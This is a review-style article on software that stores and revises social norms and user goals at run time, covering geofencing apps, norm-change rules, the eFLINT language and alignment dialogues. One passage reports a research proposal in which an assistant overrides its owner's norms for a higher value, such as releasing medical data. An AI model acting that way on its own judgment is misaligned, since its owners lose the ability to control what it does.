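# Norms that change at run time: how software represents social agreements and user goals that emerge during interaction

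## Norms, agreements and user goals in software, and why they change

Much of the software people use every day works under rules made by other people. A location-sharing app shows a child's position to her parents but not to strangers, and an office assistant program books meetings at hours that colleagues will accept. Programmers settle some of these rules at design time, before the program goes into use. Others appear only at run time, while the program is operating, as when a family agrees on a new curfew, a patient withdraws consent, or a user learns from a wrong result what he wanted in the first place. Most research on how programs can store, revise and act on such rules as people change their minds comes from multi-agent systems, a field that studies autonomous programs and people acting in a shared setting. This research uses ideas from logic, law and the study of how people use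 computers.

### Norms, goals and values

A norm is a standard of behaviour for given circumstances. It makes an action or a state of affairs obligatory, forbidden or permitted for someone, who can violate it. Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, has an operator for each status. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norms for learning programs, uses the customary letters O for obligation, F for prohibition and P for permission. If p stands for "the app shows Mary's location to her father", then O p means that the app must show it, F p that it must not, and P p that it may. Some researchers prefer the labels obligatory, optional and impermissible. "Optional" is narrower than "permitted", because anything obligatory is permitted but not optional.

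The thesis also distinguishes regulative norms, which guide conduct in this way, from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. A family usually needs both. An app can't apply the rule "Any trusted adult may see where Mary is" to an aunt until someone decides whether an aunt counts as a trusted adult. A social agreement is a set of norms that particular people have settled among themselves and can amend.

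A user goal is a state of affairs that the user wants the software to help bring about, such as Mary arriving home before dark. An app can miss a goal without violating any norm, and it can sometimes reach a goal only by violating one. Norms and goals both serve values, which are the things a person holds important, such as safety or privacy. *Socially adaptive electronic partners for improved support of children's values* (Kayal, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2018) links values to norms through the actions that norms require or forbid. An action promotes a value if it improves the situation with respect to that value, and demotes it if it makes the situation worse. In the paper's example, a father named Peter wants his daughter Mary to share her location with him between seven in the morning and nine in the evening, which serves family security. He also wants her not to share it while she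 is at school, which serves her independence. These wishes conflict throughout the school day, even though both are Peter's.

Researchers disagree on whether the definition of a norm should include sanctions, which are responses to a violation, such as a fine or a rebuke. *NormGym* (2026), a test in which a newcomer program must work out a community's hidden rule in a simulated grid world, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) likewise uses the expectation of sanctions to distinguish social norms from conventions, and separates both from moral rules, which people follow out of inner conviction whatever others do. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, leave sanctions out and define a norm as a judgement that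 some behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible, often in a particular context. This wider definition fits private life better because it includes norms that carry no penalty, such as a woman's request that an app not tell her sister where she is.

### Preventing a violation and responding to one

Researchers call it regimentation when a system makes violating a norm impossible, and enforcement when it leaves violations possible but detects and responds to them. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with public transport. A passenger can board a train without a ticket and risk a fine from an inspector, whereas a metro gate stays shut until it reads a valid ticket. A determined traveller can still break the gate, so in practice it only makes violations rare.

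*Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) formally defines both kinds of norm, modelling a system as a set of states joined by arrows. Each arrow shows what happens when every agent has picked an action. A regimenting norm redirects a forbidden arrow back to the state it started from, so the attempt changes nothing. A sanctioning norm leaves every action available. It is a triple (φ, A, S). If the agents carry out one of the combinations of actions in A from a state where the condition φ holds, the sanctions in S, which are facts such as "this agent owes a fine", become true.

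Regimentation suits prohibitions better than obligations. A barrier can stop a forbidden act, but short of extreme measures nobody can force an autonomous person or program to perform a required one, so designers use rewards and penalties instead. Regimentation is also limited when a norm concerns a physical state. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, points out that a building's control system can block a command that would leave a room too cold but cannot guarantee the temperature, because its model of the building may be wrong or omit some disturbance. Similarly, a tracking app that can withhold a message has no way to ensure that a child stays in the garden.

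A normative multi-agent system is a set of autonomous agents whose behaviour is regulated by explicit norms that they can follow or break. Under one of several definitions, recorded by Andrighetto and colleagues, the agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and the system specifies how, and how far, agents may modify them. Designers who adopt this definition need to explain why and how their norms can change at run time.

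### A virtual fence around a child

Geofencing, an ordinary consumer product, shows why that explanation matters. It uses satellite positioning to draw a virtual fence around an area that a child, or a person with dementia, should not leave, and it alerts a parent or carer if the person does. van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser (2015), in *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners*, read the product as an implementation of two norms. Write P0 for the child, P1 for the parent who wants the fence, and A for the area:

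- N1: in P1's view, P0 should not leave area A.
- N2: if P0 leaves A, and so violates N1, the system must notify P1 immediately.

N1 applies to the child, who can violate it by walking out of A. N2 applies to the software and matters only once the child has violated N1. Existing products hardwire N2 as a stimulus-response rule that sends an alert when the child's position crosses the boundary. The program doesn't record that the rule expresses one parent's wish, or what the wish was for. The programmers have in effect regimented N2, so the app cannot depart from it even when doing so would serve everyone.

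Suppose another person, P2, is preparing a birthday surprise for P1 and does not want P1 to see where the child is that afternoon. P2's norm is reasonable, but the app accepts norms only from P1. P2 therefore cannot enter it, and the app violates it without recording a violation.

A different problem arises if P2 is the child's other parent, who comes home unexpectedly early and takes the child grocery shopping. This time the product contains the relevant norms. The child has left A, which violates N1, and N2 triggers the alert. But the child is with a parent, so the alert does nothing for her safety and frightens P1 needlessly.

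A rule that suppresses the alert whenever P2's phone is next to the child's would also suppress it when P2 has left the phone in the child's bag, or after a separation in which a court has restricted P2's visits. Each of those cases would need its own rule. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues think that adding exceptions misses the source of the problem, which is that the right norms depend on facts that keep changing. People's abilities change, as with dementia. Relatives and carers with their own values join and leave a person's circle. Whether a situation is unsafe may depend on the neighbourhood, the activity and who else is there. Developers don't know these things about a family at design time, and the family doesn't know what they will be next year.

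Van Riemsdijk and colleagues draw on *Curing Robot Autism* (2013), in which the roboticist Kaminka complained that researchers give robots social behaviour by adding rules for one task at a time. He objected that this takes a lot of effort, limits what the robot can deal with, and produces rules that do not carry over to the next task. Researchers who built teams of cooperating programs in the 1990s had already found it impractical to keep adding task-specific coordination rules, and had turned to general mechanisms for teamwork. Kaminka proposed building general social abilities into robots, such as recognising other agents and inferring their intentions. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues agree with his diagnosis but leave more of the work to the people concerned.

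People also cannot list exceptions in advance, even to their own instructions. Olson and colleagues imagine a woman called Karli who tells an assistant not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says that it may tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. After she has children, she says that it must share her health conditions with them. She did not mention these exceptions at the start because she had no husband or children. Each later instruction makes an exception to the first, which she never withdraws.

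### An assistant whose norms people can edit

As a remedy, van Riemsdijk and colleagues propose a Socially Adaptive Electronic Partner (SAEP), an assistant that belongs to one owner and stores its norms as explicit data, separate from the program code. People in the owner's social circle who have the appropriate rights can add and change norms while the assistant is running, and the assistant can reason about the norms before acting. P2 could add the birthday norm for one afternoon. In the shopping case, the assistant could work out that the child has left A but is with a trusted person, so her safety, which the norm is meant to protect, is not at risk and the warning to P1 may be unnecessary.

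A store of norms is still a list of rules, and it may need as many exceptions as the hardwired list did. Letting people write norms at run time moves the work to those who know the circumstances, but does not remove it. Linking norms to values could shorten the list, since one judgement that the child is safe can replace many separate exceptions. However, the software must then judge safety, which is much harder than measuring distance from a line.

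Van Riemsdijk and colleagues described a research programme rather than a finished system, and divided the open problems into interaction, reasoning and ethics.

Before people can interact with the assistant about norms, someone must choose a language for expressing them. It has to be rich enough for what families want to express and simple enough for them to use, and finding out what they want means studying their lives. People also need to see when a violation has happened or is about to happen, understand why the assistant counts it as a violation, and tell the assistant how to handle it. An earlier project with office assistants found that adaptation could unsettle users, even where it improved the assistant's behaviour, because the assistant did not behave the same way every day.

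The reasoning problems start before a norm takes effect. Earlier research mostly examined whether a self-interested agent would want to comply, weighing the benefits against the likely sanction. For a SAEP, the more pressing question is whether it can comply. Before adopting a norm, it should check that the norm is compatible with those it already holds and with its own abilities. For example, it may be unable to warn a parent if the phone has no signal. If it finds no way to comply, it should go back to the person who made the request. It should also anticipate violations, because earlier notice leaves more possible remedies. It might learn some norms by watching how people behave, although van Riemsdijk and colleagues suggest that norms affecting safety may need an explicit statement from a person.

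Under the proposal, an assistant should sometimes violate a norm for the sake of a higher value, for instance by releasing its owner's medical data after an accident to a helper who has no medical certificate. It should also refuse some uses, such as a school's attempt to use the fence to find out whether a child is skipping classes. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues concede that letting people edit norms creates new opportunities for abuse, and they doubt that anyone will ever solve the ethical problems completely. TU Delft, which hosted the project, promised both formal guarantees about the software's behaviour and flexibility in unforeseen circumstances. These are hard to reconcile, because the more freely people can rewrite the norms, the less a developer can guarantee beforehand.

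Kayal and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving two versions of a location-sharing app to children aged six to eleven at Dutch day-care centres. Thirty-four children took part, 31 of them in both sessions. In the basic version, a child chose which lists of people could see her check-ins. The other version added commitments, which are promises from one user to another. For example, a child could propose that Paula let him see her check-ins whenever she was at the park, and Paula could accept or reject the commitment, or delete it later. On a scale from 0 to 10, the children expected the version with commitments to give more support for friendship (7.4 against 6.8) and independence (6.6 against 6.2), and they found it more usable (8.2 against 7.3). Expected support for family security did not differ significantly.

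Children of primary-school age managed editable agreements, which makes it hard to argue that such agreements are too cumbersome for ordinary users. The result is weak evidence for anything more, because the children were predicting how an app would affect their lives after about an hour with each version, no parents took part, and the researchers had written many of the tasks to make the commitment menu useful.

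In 2015, Van Riemsdijk and colleagues mentioned the family locator Life360 as an app with five to ten million installs; by the third quarter of 2026 it had 107.7 million monthly users, according to The Bull's *Life360 Shares Fall 15% On Earnings* (2026). Assistants built on large language models can now understand a request like P2's without special notation, but they still have to determine whose request it is. Chen, Lu and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) and found that such assistants often still organise memory, permissions and authority around a single user, even when families and groups of friends share them. Standard chat formats have one role for human input, so an assistant may mistake a bystander's words for its owner's, or show one person's stored data to another. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests whether a shared voice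 agent keeps track of who asked for what and reconciles competing goals within each person's authority.

### What makes changing agreements hard to encode

- Several people write the norms, and they differ in what they want and in their right to decide it.
- People leave most exceptions unstated, often because the circumstances that call for them have not yet arisen.
- A norm may change while a duty under it is already running, as when a parent moves the curfew after the child has set out for home, so a program must track the general rule and the particular duty separately.
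- Norms that are each reasonable can conflict, meaning that no course of action satisfies all of them.
- The software may be unable to comply with a new norm, because it lacks the means or because compliance depends on what its owner does.
- A rule can drift away from its purpose, so that an alert meant to keep a child safe ends up reporting trips to the grocer's.

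## Storing norms as data that a running program can rewrite

A program that stores "home by nine" as a single entry can't distinguish a new curfew for future evenings from a change to tonight's curfew for a child already on her way home.

In *Programming Norm Change*, Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer (2010) store general rules separately from particular duties and let programmers specify how either may change. The software they discuss regulates a multi-agent system from outside. It records the facts and the norms in force while agents written by other people join, act and leave.

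### Norm schemes and norm instances

A norm scheme is a general conditional rule with variables. It consists of a label that identifies the rule, a condition that triggers it, an obligation or prohibition, and a deadline. The page limit of an academic conference could take this form, where P stands for any paper:

pageLimit(P): ⟨submitted(P), F(pages(P) > 15), reviewing⟩

In words, once someone has submitted a paper, it must not exceed 15 pages, and this holds until reviewing begins.

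A scheme places no duty on anyone until its condition comes true for a particular case. When paper 547 arrives, the fact submitted(547) matches the condition if 547 takes the place of P. That replacement is a substitution, written θ = {P ↦ 547}. The program applies θ to the rest of the scheme and stores the result, a norm instance:

pageLimit(547): ⟨F(pages(547) > 15), reviewing⟩

The instance contains no variables and no longer needs the condition, which has already been met. If 200 papers come in, the program holds one scheme and 200 instances.

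An agent violates an obligation O(x) if the deadline arrives and x has not come true, and violates a prohibition F(x) if x is true at some point before the deadline. A deadline is a state of affairs, such as "reviewing has begun" or "the child is home", and need not be a clock time.

Other programs may also need to read the instances. In *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues put instances and sanctions in a tuple space, a shared store of records, alongside facts about the environment. An agent can then look up its current duties the same way it looks up those facts.

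Storing norms as data does not mean that anyone can change them. Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013), in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, also store norms as conditional rules. When an action or event makes a rule applicable at run time, their system assigns the resulting rights and duties to agents. In one example, the secretary of a club must distribute the agenda a week before the annual meeting. If Harry, the secretary, hands the post to someone else, the duty passes to his successor without any edit to the rule. Much of what looks like norm change in a family also leaves the rules unchanged. When an aunt becomes a trusted adult, an existing rule gives her permission to see where Mary is. Changing a curfew time, by contrast, requires changing the rule itself.

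### Three kinds of change

In the 2010 design, the programmer can write three kinds of norm change rules. Each rule has a condition on the current facts and specifies which schemes or instances the program should remove and what should replace them.

The simplest kind of rule changes only instances of a norm. For example, a conference chair might let the author of paper 547 use 16 pages because of a printing problem. The program rewrites that one instance, and the next author to submit gets the usual limit.

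An instance-preserving change alters the scheme but not existing instances. Anyone who already has a duty keeps it in its old form, and the new scheme applies only to later cases.

An instance-revising change alters the scheme together with the instances that came from it. To write this as a step from one state of the program to the next, let σ be the set of facts, Δ the set of schemes and δ the set of instances. Suppose that a change rule replaces a scheme s with a set of schemes B. Write sθ for the instance that s yields under the substitution θ, and let Θ be the set of all substitutions for which sθ is currently in δ. In simplified notation, if the rule's condition is true in σ and s is in Δ, the program makes this transition:

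⟨σ, Δ, δ⟩ → ⟨σ, (Δ ∖ {s}) ∪ B, (δ ∖ {sθ : θ ∈ Θ}) ∪ {bθ : b ∈ B, θ ∈ Θ}⟩

The middle part replaces the scheme s with the schemes in B. The last part removes every instance of s and, for each one removed, adds an instance of every scheme in B with the same values filled in. An instance-preserving change has the same middle part but leaves δ unchanged, and a change only to instances leaves Δ unchanged.

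The program needs to reuse the old substitutions because it can't just delete the old instances and wait for the new schemes to produce replacements, as the event that triggers a scheme may be over. If "the child leaves for the park" triggers the curfew and the child left an hour ago, deleting tonight's duty would leave her with no curfew. The program also uses the label here, to identify which instances came from s.

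### The page limit, step by step

In the conference example, the organisers have a rule in case their page limit proves unrealistic. If more than ten papers have been submitted and over 25% of them exceed the 15-page limit, the program splits the limit into two schemes. The minimum number of papers keeps the program from reacting to a handful of cases. With only two submissions, a single long paper would be 50% of the total.

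The mechanism is the same whatever the two new schemes contain. Suppose that one forbids more than 15 pages of main text and the other more than two pages of references:

textLimit(P): ⟨submitted(P), F(textPages(P) > 15), reviewing⟩

referenceLimit(P): ⟨submitted(P), F(referencePages(P) > 2), reviewing⟩

Suppose also that paper 547 has 15 pages of text and two of references.

1. Paper 547 arrives. The program creates the instance pageLimit(547), which the paper violates, because it has 17 pages in all.
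2. More papers arrive, until twelve are in and four of them exceed 15 pages. Twelve is more than ten, and a third is more than 25%, so the condition of the change rule is true.
3. The program removes the scheme pageLimit(P) and adds textLimit(P) and referenceLimit(P).
4. It collects the substitutions behind the existing instances. One of them is {P ↦ 547}.
5. It removes pageLimit(547) and adds textLimit(547) and referenceLimit(547). The paper complies with both.
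6. Paper 548 arrives. The old scheme no longer exists, so the program creates two instances for this paper by the ordinary route.

After the last step, the same limits apply to both authors, although one submitted before the change and the other after it. An instance-preserving rule would have skipped steps 4 and 5, leaving the author of paper 547 in breach of a limit that did not apply to anyone who submitted later.

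The transition does not change the recorded facts, so if the program had already recorded that paper 547's author owed a fine, the fine would remain. Legal systems have separate operations for changes that apply to the past. Gómez-Sebastià, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues distinguish prospective from retroactive changes in software that monitors norms in *Towards runtime support for norm change from a monitoring perspective*.

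### When existing duties should stay

Registration for the same conference calls for both kinds of scheme change. Suppose anyone who registers must pay 300 euros by 1 June, and the organisers later raise the fee to 400 euros. People who have registered but not yet paid made their decision at the old price, so they should keep the duty to pay 300 euros. Only new registrants should owe 400, so the programmer wants an instance-preserving change.

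Now suppose the organisers keep the fee but extend the payment deadline to 15 June. Here the existing duties should change with the scheme. Otherwise, people who registered before the change would have to pay two weeks before everyone else, and the program would record violations against those who relied on the announcement.

A program could apply changes to existing duties whenever they help the people who have them. That rule would handle both of these cases, but not a reduction of the fee. Some organisers would give early registrants the lower price and others would hold them to the price they accepted, and the norm itself doesn't specify which to do. Tightening an existing duty can also make it impossible to meet. If a mother moves the curfew from nine to eight at ten minutes to eight, and her daughter is half an hour from home, the girl cannot comply with a revised curfew tonight. The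 2010 design provides both operations and leaves the choice to whoever writes the change rule. A parent typing a new curfew into a phone would need some way to express the same choice, because "from now on" can mean either.

### What the 2010 design leaves open

More than one change rule may be applicable at the same time, and the design does not fix the order in which they apply, so the same submissions can lead to different norms. For example, the conference might have a second rule that cuts the limit to 12 pages once more than ten papers have been submitted, to reduce the reviewers' work. Both this rule and the splitting rule replace the scheme pageLimit(P), so whichever the program applies first prevents the other from applying. The authors end up with two limits if the splitting rule is applied first, and a single limit of 12 pages if the second rule is.

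The programmer is also responsible for keeping the norms consistent. A change rule can add a duty to include full proofs even when the existing norms leave no room for them. *A Dynamic Logic of Norm Change*, a later paper by Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer, provides a logic for proving what adding certain norms will do to a system, but someone still has to carry out the proof before the change goes live.

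Undoing a change safely requires a record of the earlier state as well as a reversed rule. Running the change backwards removes the schemes in B and restores s, but this recovers the original schemes only if none of those in B was there already. If the conference had a separate limit on references before the split, running the split backwards would delete it. The instances are harder to restore. If the old scheme mentioned both a paper and its author and the new ones mention only the paper, the program cannot recover the author's name from the revised instances. Some instances may also have expired in the meantime.

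The most serious limit for software in a family is that the programmer fixes the rules for changing norms in advance. The conference organisers had to foresee that authors might overrun the page limit, decide that 25% was too many, and write the replacement schemes before the first paper came in. Nobody could have done that for the birthday surprise a relative was preparing. Layered protocols loosen this restriction by letting participants at one level alter the rules of the level below. A more direct solution is to let people send the program, while it is running, norms that its developers never wrote.

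### eFLINT: norms as types

eFLINT, a programming language developed at the University of Amsterdam, works in this way. Its designers had laws, regulations and contracts in mind, which legislators and courts keep revising while organisations are applying them. The name is short for "executable FLINT", after a notation in which legal experts write down their interpretation of a legal text. Software experts then turn that interpretation into eFLINT code, and an interpreter, the program that runs the code, checks what people do against it. A retrospective by van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, describes the language as it stands after several redesigns.

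An eFLINT specification declares types, and the state of the program records which instances of each type currently hold. Fact types cover ordinary information, such as who is a bidder at an auction. Act types describe actions, the conditions under which someone may perform them, and their effects. Event types are similar, but no one performs them. Duty types cover obligations, each with a holder who must do something and a claimant who is entitled to it. This pairing comes from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who analysed law as relations between people.

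Van Binsbergen and colleagues illustrate the language with an auction of a watch that has a minimum price of 100. Alice, Bob and Chloe raise their hands five times in total, and Bob raises his last. The first raised hand counts as a bid of 100, and if each later one adds 10, Bob's final bid is 140. When the auctioneer ends the bidding, this creates a duty to pay 140, with Bob as holder and the auctioneer as claimant. Bob violates the duty if he delays payment unduly. The specification includes both the duties and the rule that a raised hand counts as a bid, which is a constitutive norm.

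The declaration of the payment duty roughly corresponds to a norm scheme, and Bob's debt is a norm instance. Unlike a norm scheme, a duty type in eFLINT has no separate slot for a deadline, but missing a deadline can be one of its violation conditions. The language also has no built-in clock, so the surrounding software must report that a deadline has passed.

eFLINT also separates permission from power, the ability to change other people's duties and permissions. Performing a forbidden action raises a violation, but the action still has its effects. If someone other than the auctioneer ended the bidding, the interpreter would record a violation and Bob would owe the money all the same. A programmer who wants unauthorised acts to have no effect must write that condition explicitly. In a shared family app this detail matters a great deal, since a permission that a stranger grants improperly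 would otherwise take effect.

### What eFLINT lets people alter during execution

In the first version, from 2019, a user supplied a complete specification and then ran a scenario against it. This suited historical cases, but not cases in which the rules were still developing. The second version, from 2021, let a user enter a program piece by piece, as in languages such as Python. The user can use each piece, which van Binsbergen and colleagues call a phrase, to declare a new type, extend an old one, report an action or ask a question. The interpreter therefore receives new norms and new facts in the same way.

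Extending a type adds a clause to it. What the addition does depends on how eFLINT combines several clauses of the same kind:

| Clause added | How several combine | Effect of adding one |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | All must hold | Fewer actions are permitted, or a duty applies in fewer cases |
| Derivation rule | Any one is enough | More facts, permissions or duties hold |
| Violation condition (duties only) | Any one is enough | There are more ways to violate the duty |
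| Effect of an action | All take place together | Each performance of the action changes more |

An extension can therefore express an exception without touching the original rule. Suppose that a family app has a duty type called notify, under which it must alert a parent when the child leaves an area. The birthday exception could look like this:

```
Bool surprise
Extend Duty notify Conditioned by Not(surprise())
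+surprise().
```

The first line declares a fact that is either true or false. The second makes the duty apply only while that fact is false, and the third sets the fact to true. From then on, the app can stay silent without violating its duty. In the evening, the phrase `-surprise().` brings the duty back. These lines only release the app from its duty to send the alert. To forbid the alert, the relative would have to add the same precondition to the action of sending it.

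Extensions only add clauses. To remove one, a programmer declares the whole type again, and the later declaration overrides the earlier one.

Actions within a specification can create and end instances, including duties and permissions, but only a new phrase from outside can alter the types. eFLINT doesn't let programmers switch between instance-preserving and instance-revising change. Whether a change affects existing duties depends on where the programmer put the information. The price of the watch is a field in Bob's duty, so a later rise in minimum prices doesn't affect what he owes. Violation conditions belong to the type, so a new one applies at once to every payment duty, including Bob's. The conference's fee and payment deadline would differ in the same way, but as a side effect of how someone declared the types, perhaps years before anyone thought of changing them.

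A similar choice arises when a norm should cover everyone in a group. Van Binsbergen and colleagues give the example of the statement `+rich(person)`, which makes every person known at that moment rich, but not Chloe if she joins afterwards. A derivation rule stating that every person is rich would include her, because the interpreter recomputes what follows from the rules in each state. A parent who tells an app that relatives may see Mary's location has to choose whether the permission covers only her current relatives or whoever is a relative at any given time.

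Changing the fields of a type causes problems for existing records. If the organisers of an auction decide that every payment duty must also name a currency, Bob's existing duty has no field for it. Database engineers call the repair of old records data migration. Van Binsbergen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how to do this in eFLINT. Paper 547 solves essentially the same problem with an instance-revising rule, in which the programmer states how the old instance becomes the new ones.

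eFLINT goes further than the 2010 design in undoing changes. Its main interpreter keeps a history of its past states and can return to an earlier one, so users can try out an action or a rule and then take it back. However, this cancels everything that has happened since that state, not only the change of norm.

The language can also handle missing information. If a programmer marks a type as open, the interpreter does not treat a fact of that type as false just because nobody has asserted it. If it needs such a fact, it stops and queries the surrounding software. A location app could use this to check whether the child is with a trusted adult before determining whether an alert is due.

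Consistency remains a weak point. eFLINT treats a prohibition as the absence of permission, so an explicit permission and an explicit prohibition cannot coexist, and the language cannot give one norm priority over another. Rules that look sensible individually can also form a circular definition. Van Binsbergen and colleagues give the example of a rule under which a bidder becomes the auctioneer if nobody else is the auctioneer. With two bidders, either could become the auctioneer. The original interpreter would pick one, and users could not predict which. A newer version, eFLINT-clingo, translates the specification for the logic solver Clingo. It reports two possible answers in a case like this and none for a contradiction, so the programmer at least learns that the rules need repair.

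### Where eFLINT has been used

Van Binsbergen and colleagues list eleven software systems that incorporate eFLINT. Most are prototypes built by researchers and students. In one, programs called normative advisors reason about norms for other agents and can modify their interpretation of a norm while running. In another, a medical consortium's agreement on data processing defines terms that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, leaves vague, such as "undue delay". The law and the agreement are coded separately, so the consortium can amend its agreement without changing the formal version of the law.

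*Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) likewise combines GDPR norms with data-sharing agreements, and gives this as a reason for choosing eFLINT. It adds that other languages with the right logical capabilities would also have worked, which suggests that the benefit comes more from storing norms explicitly than from any feature of eFLINT.

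The prototype closest to norm change at run time is a case management system for civil servants who decide on requests such as permits. The interpreter keeps track of each case, and the system builds its screens from the specification, so a new rule can produce a new button or form field without anyone reprogramming the interface. To prepare for such a tool, Verheijen (2024) interviewed seven potential users from four organisations in *Automating Compliance in Government Organisations using eFLINT*. Participants wanted to simulate how a new or amended law would affect a case and other norms before it took effect. One also wanted the system to store each case so that a colleague new to it could understand what was done and why. The sample was small, and five of the seven already knew eFLINT, so the interviews are better evidence of what such users need than of whether newcomers could use the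 language. Van Binsbergen and colleagues themselves consider eFLINT unsuitable for legal experts who don't program. Neither version of the interpreter can yet report which rules and statements made a given fact true.

Only one of the eleven systems is an operational service. A Dutch data-exchange platform, part of a programme managed by the country's infrastructure ministry, has used eFLINT since October 2025 to check transactions against the GDPR and the platform's own governance rules. The specification in force on 23 April 2026 had 1,543 lines, and its maintainers keep extending and refining it. The most complex of four sample scenarios took 3.7 seconds to evaluate with eFLINT-clingo and more than 19 seconds with the original interpreter.

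The platform runs on eFLINT-clingo, which is fast but makes norms harder to change at run time. It reads a complete specification and a complete scenario before it evaluates anything. It does not yet accept new norms as phrases, and it cannot pause to request a missing fact. To change a rule, users must keep the specification themselves, edit it, and call the interpreter again. The version that lets people rewrite norms during execution is slower, and its designers call its speed impractical for anything beyond basic examples.

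## Learning a user's goals and rules through conversation

Most parents will tell an assistant what they want in ordinary language rather than write norms in eFLINT. They will leave things out and correct the assistant when it gets something wrong. The assistant must turn what they say into entries it can store and revise. Sometimes it must also find out goals they have not yet put into words.

### Alignment dialogues

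In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) called such conversations "alignment dialogues" and gave them a structure. In these dialogues, a user and a program try to bring the program's help into line with what the user wants or needs, or to keep it there. Chen and colleagues had in mind behaviour support agents, programs that help people exercise, eat better or take their medicine.

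In one example, a user named John no longer likes the exercise schedule he gave his agent when he set it up. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation, and he says he hasn't but wants more variety, including swimming. A log of skipped workouts would not have shown whether he had lost motivation or wanted more variety.

The usual alternative is to infer what people want from records of what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, uses observed behaviour to estimate a reward function, a numerical measure of what the person seems to be pursuing. Chen and colleagues object that such records cover past and present behaviour, whereas people use a support agent to change how they behave. Users also find it hard to see how the data led to a piece of advice, so they can't easily correct it. A health app's provider can also use the same techniques to steer people towards its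 own ends. In a conversation, a user can state goals, values and reasons directly, and the agent can explain its advice in the same terms.

A mismatch can arise because the agent reasons badly, because its model of the user was wrong from the start, or because the user's circumstances, mood, health or goals have changed. Different changes need different repairs, since rain should cancel only today's run, while a new goal should alter every later recommendation. An agent can also give the right advice for the wrong reason. In another scenario it advises John to cycle to work for his health, and he does cycle, but to help the environment. His behaviour doesn't reveal the error, which will matter once the two goals conflict, for example if the agent suggests driving to a gym.

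The user can open the dialogue with a complaint, or the agent can open it after unexpected behaviour or at a regular check-in. They first discuss the immediate issue in what Chen and colleagues call a support conversation. The agent may reschedule John's run, cancel it, or try to persuade him to go. If this doesn't resolve the issue, or if the agent needs to know more for the future, it moves to a user model conversation about John's reasons and values, and may update what it has stored about him.

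### What people thought of the dialogues

In *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) report on two online focus groups in which a total of 13 adults, with an average age of 26, compared versions of written dialogues of this kind. The dialogues covered six scenarios, all about a person named John. In some versions the agent stayed with the immediate problem, and in others it went on to ask about his values.

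Most participants preferred the agent not to probe, and found its deeper questions annoying or irrelevant even when they understood why it was asking. When the agent acknowledged a value behind John's choice, such as comfort, they thought it sounded sarcastic or passive-aggressive. They also found it odd for the agent to ask whether a lapse was a one-off, although the answer would determine whether it should change its model. They preferred the agent to suggest practical alternatives, such as moving a workout to another day, rather than simply accept that John would skip it. They wanted the agent to start the conversation, as long as the user could have a say.

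This result is awkward because the user model conversation is where the agent learns something it can reuse. The result is also preliminary, since the participants were young and few, and they read scripts about a fictional man instead of talking to a program about themselves. The study can't show whether they disliked questions about values in general or the wording and timing of these questions.

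Participants often asked why the system didn't simply learn from their behaviour. Chen and colleagues suspect a trade-off between privacy, effort and correctness, because an agent that neither tracks people nor asks them questions is unlikely to give correct advice. They suggest that the agent show empathy when it points out a lapse, offer alternatives, and give factual explanations for its advice.

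### Changing a robot's rules in plain English

Once a user has said what she wants, the program has to store it in some form. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) translate English sentences into temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as G for "always" and F for "at some point".

Their example is a robot on an errand to a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. Its owner wants both but has given it enough money for only one. The robot's two norms can be written like this:

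∀x. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x))

∀x. F (leave ∧ holding(x))

The first rule forbids the robot from ever leaving the shop with something it hasn't bought, and the second requires it to leave with everything. The robot can't satisfy both, and the ban on stealing has priority, so it buys the glasses and leaves the watch. If the owner asks why it didn't bring everything, the robot works out that it would have had to steal the glasses, and explains that this would have been worse than coming back without the watch.

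The owner can add a norm with "you must" or "you must not", and remove one with "you may" or "you don't have to". If she tells the robot after the errand that it must not leave the shop, it adds the ban and checks its past behaviour against the new rule. When asked which rules it broke, the robot now includes leaving the shop. This helps the owner see what her new rule covers, but it would be an unfair basis for blame, because the rule did not exist when the robot left.

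She can also test a change before making it. If she asks the robot to suppose that it didn't have to leave with everything, it plans the errand again under the remaining norm and answers that it would have left the shop without breaking any rule. She learns that only the norm she was about to drop makes the robot buy anything. If she still wants the change, she can say "make it so" to put it into effect. A parent could ask the same kind of question to find out which alerts would stop if an aunt became a trusted adult.

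The translation covers only a small part of the logic. Each norm has one temporal operator, so the owner can't say that whenever a child leaves the park, the robot must eventually tell the child's father. That rule needs an F ("eventually") inside a G ("always"). A user must also specify a norm exactly to remove it. Karli first told her assistant to keep her medical records private and later let it tell her husband about her prescriptions. Her permission would match no stored norm, because the ban was broader. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest approximate matching or a clarifying question, but Karli needs a way to keep the ban and make an exception to it.

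### A user model with exceptions and priorities

Default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, has rules that hold unless something speaks against them. Wolff, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*, use it for a support agent whose model the user can correct. The agent has a knowledge base K, which it treats as certain, and a set D of default rules. Each rule has this form:

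φ : ψ / ψ

It means that if φ holds, and ψ is consistent with what the agent has concluded so far, the agent concludes ψ. Suppose that K contains three entries: it is not raining, the user wants only one workout a day, and a high-intensity workout is either a run or a session on the rowing machine. D contains two rules:

¬rain : run / run

true : row / row

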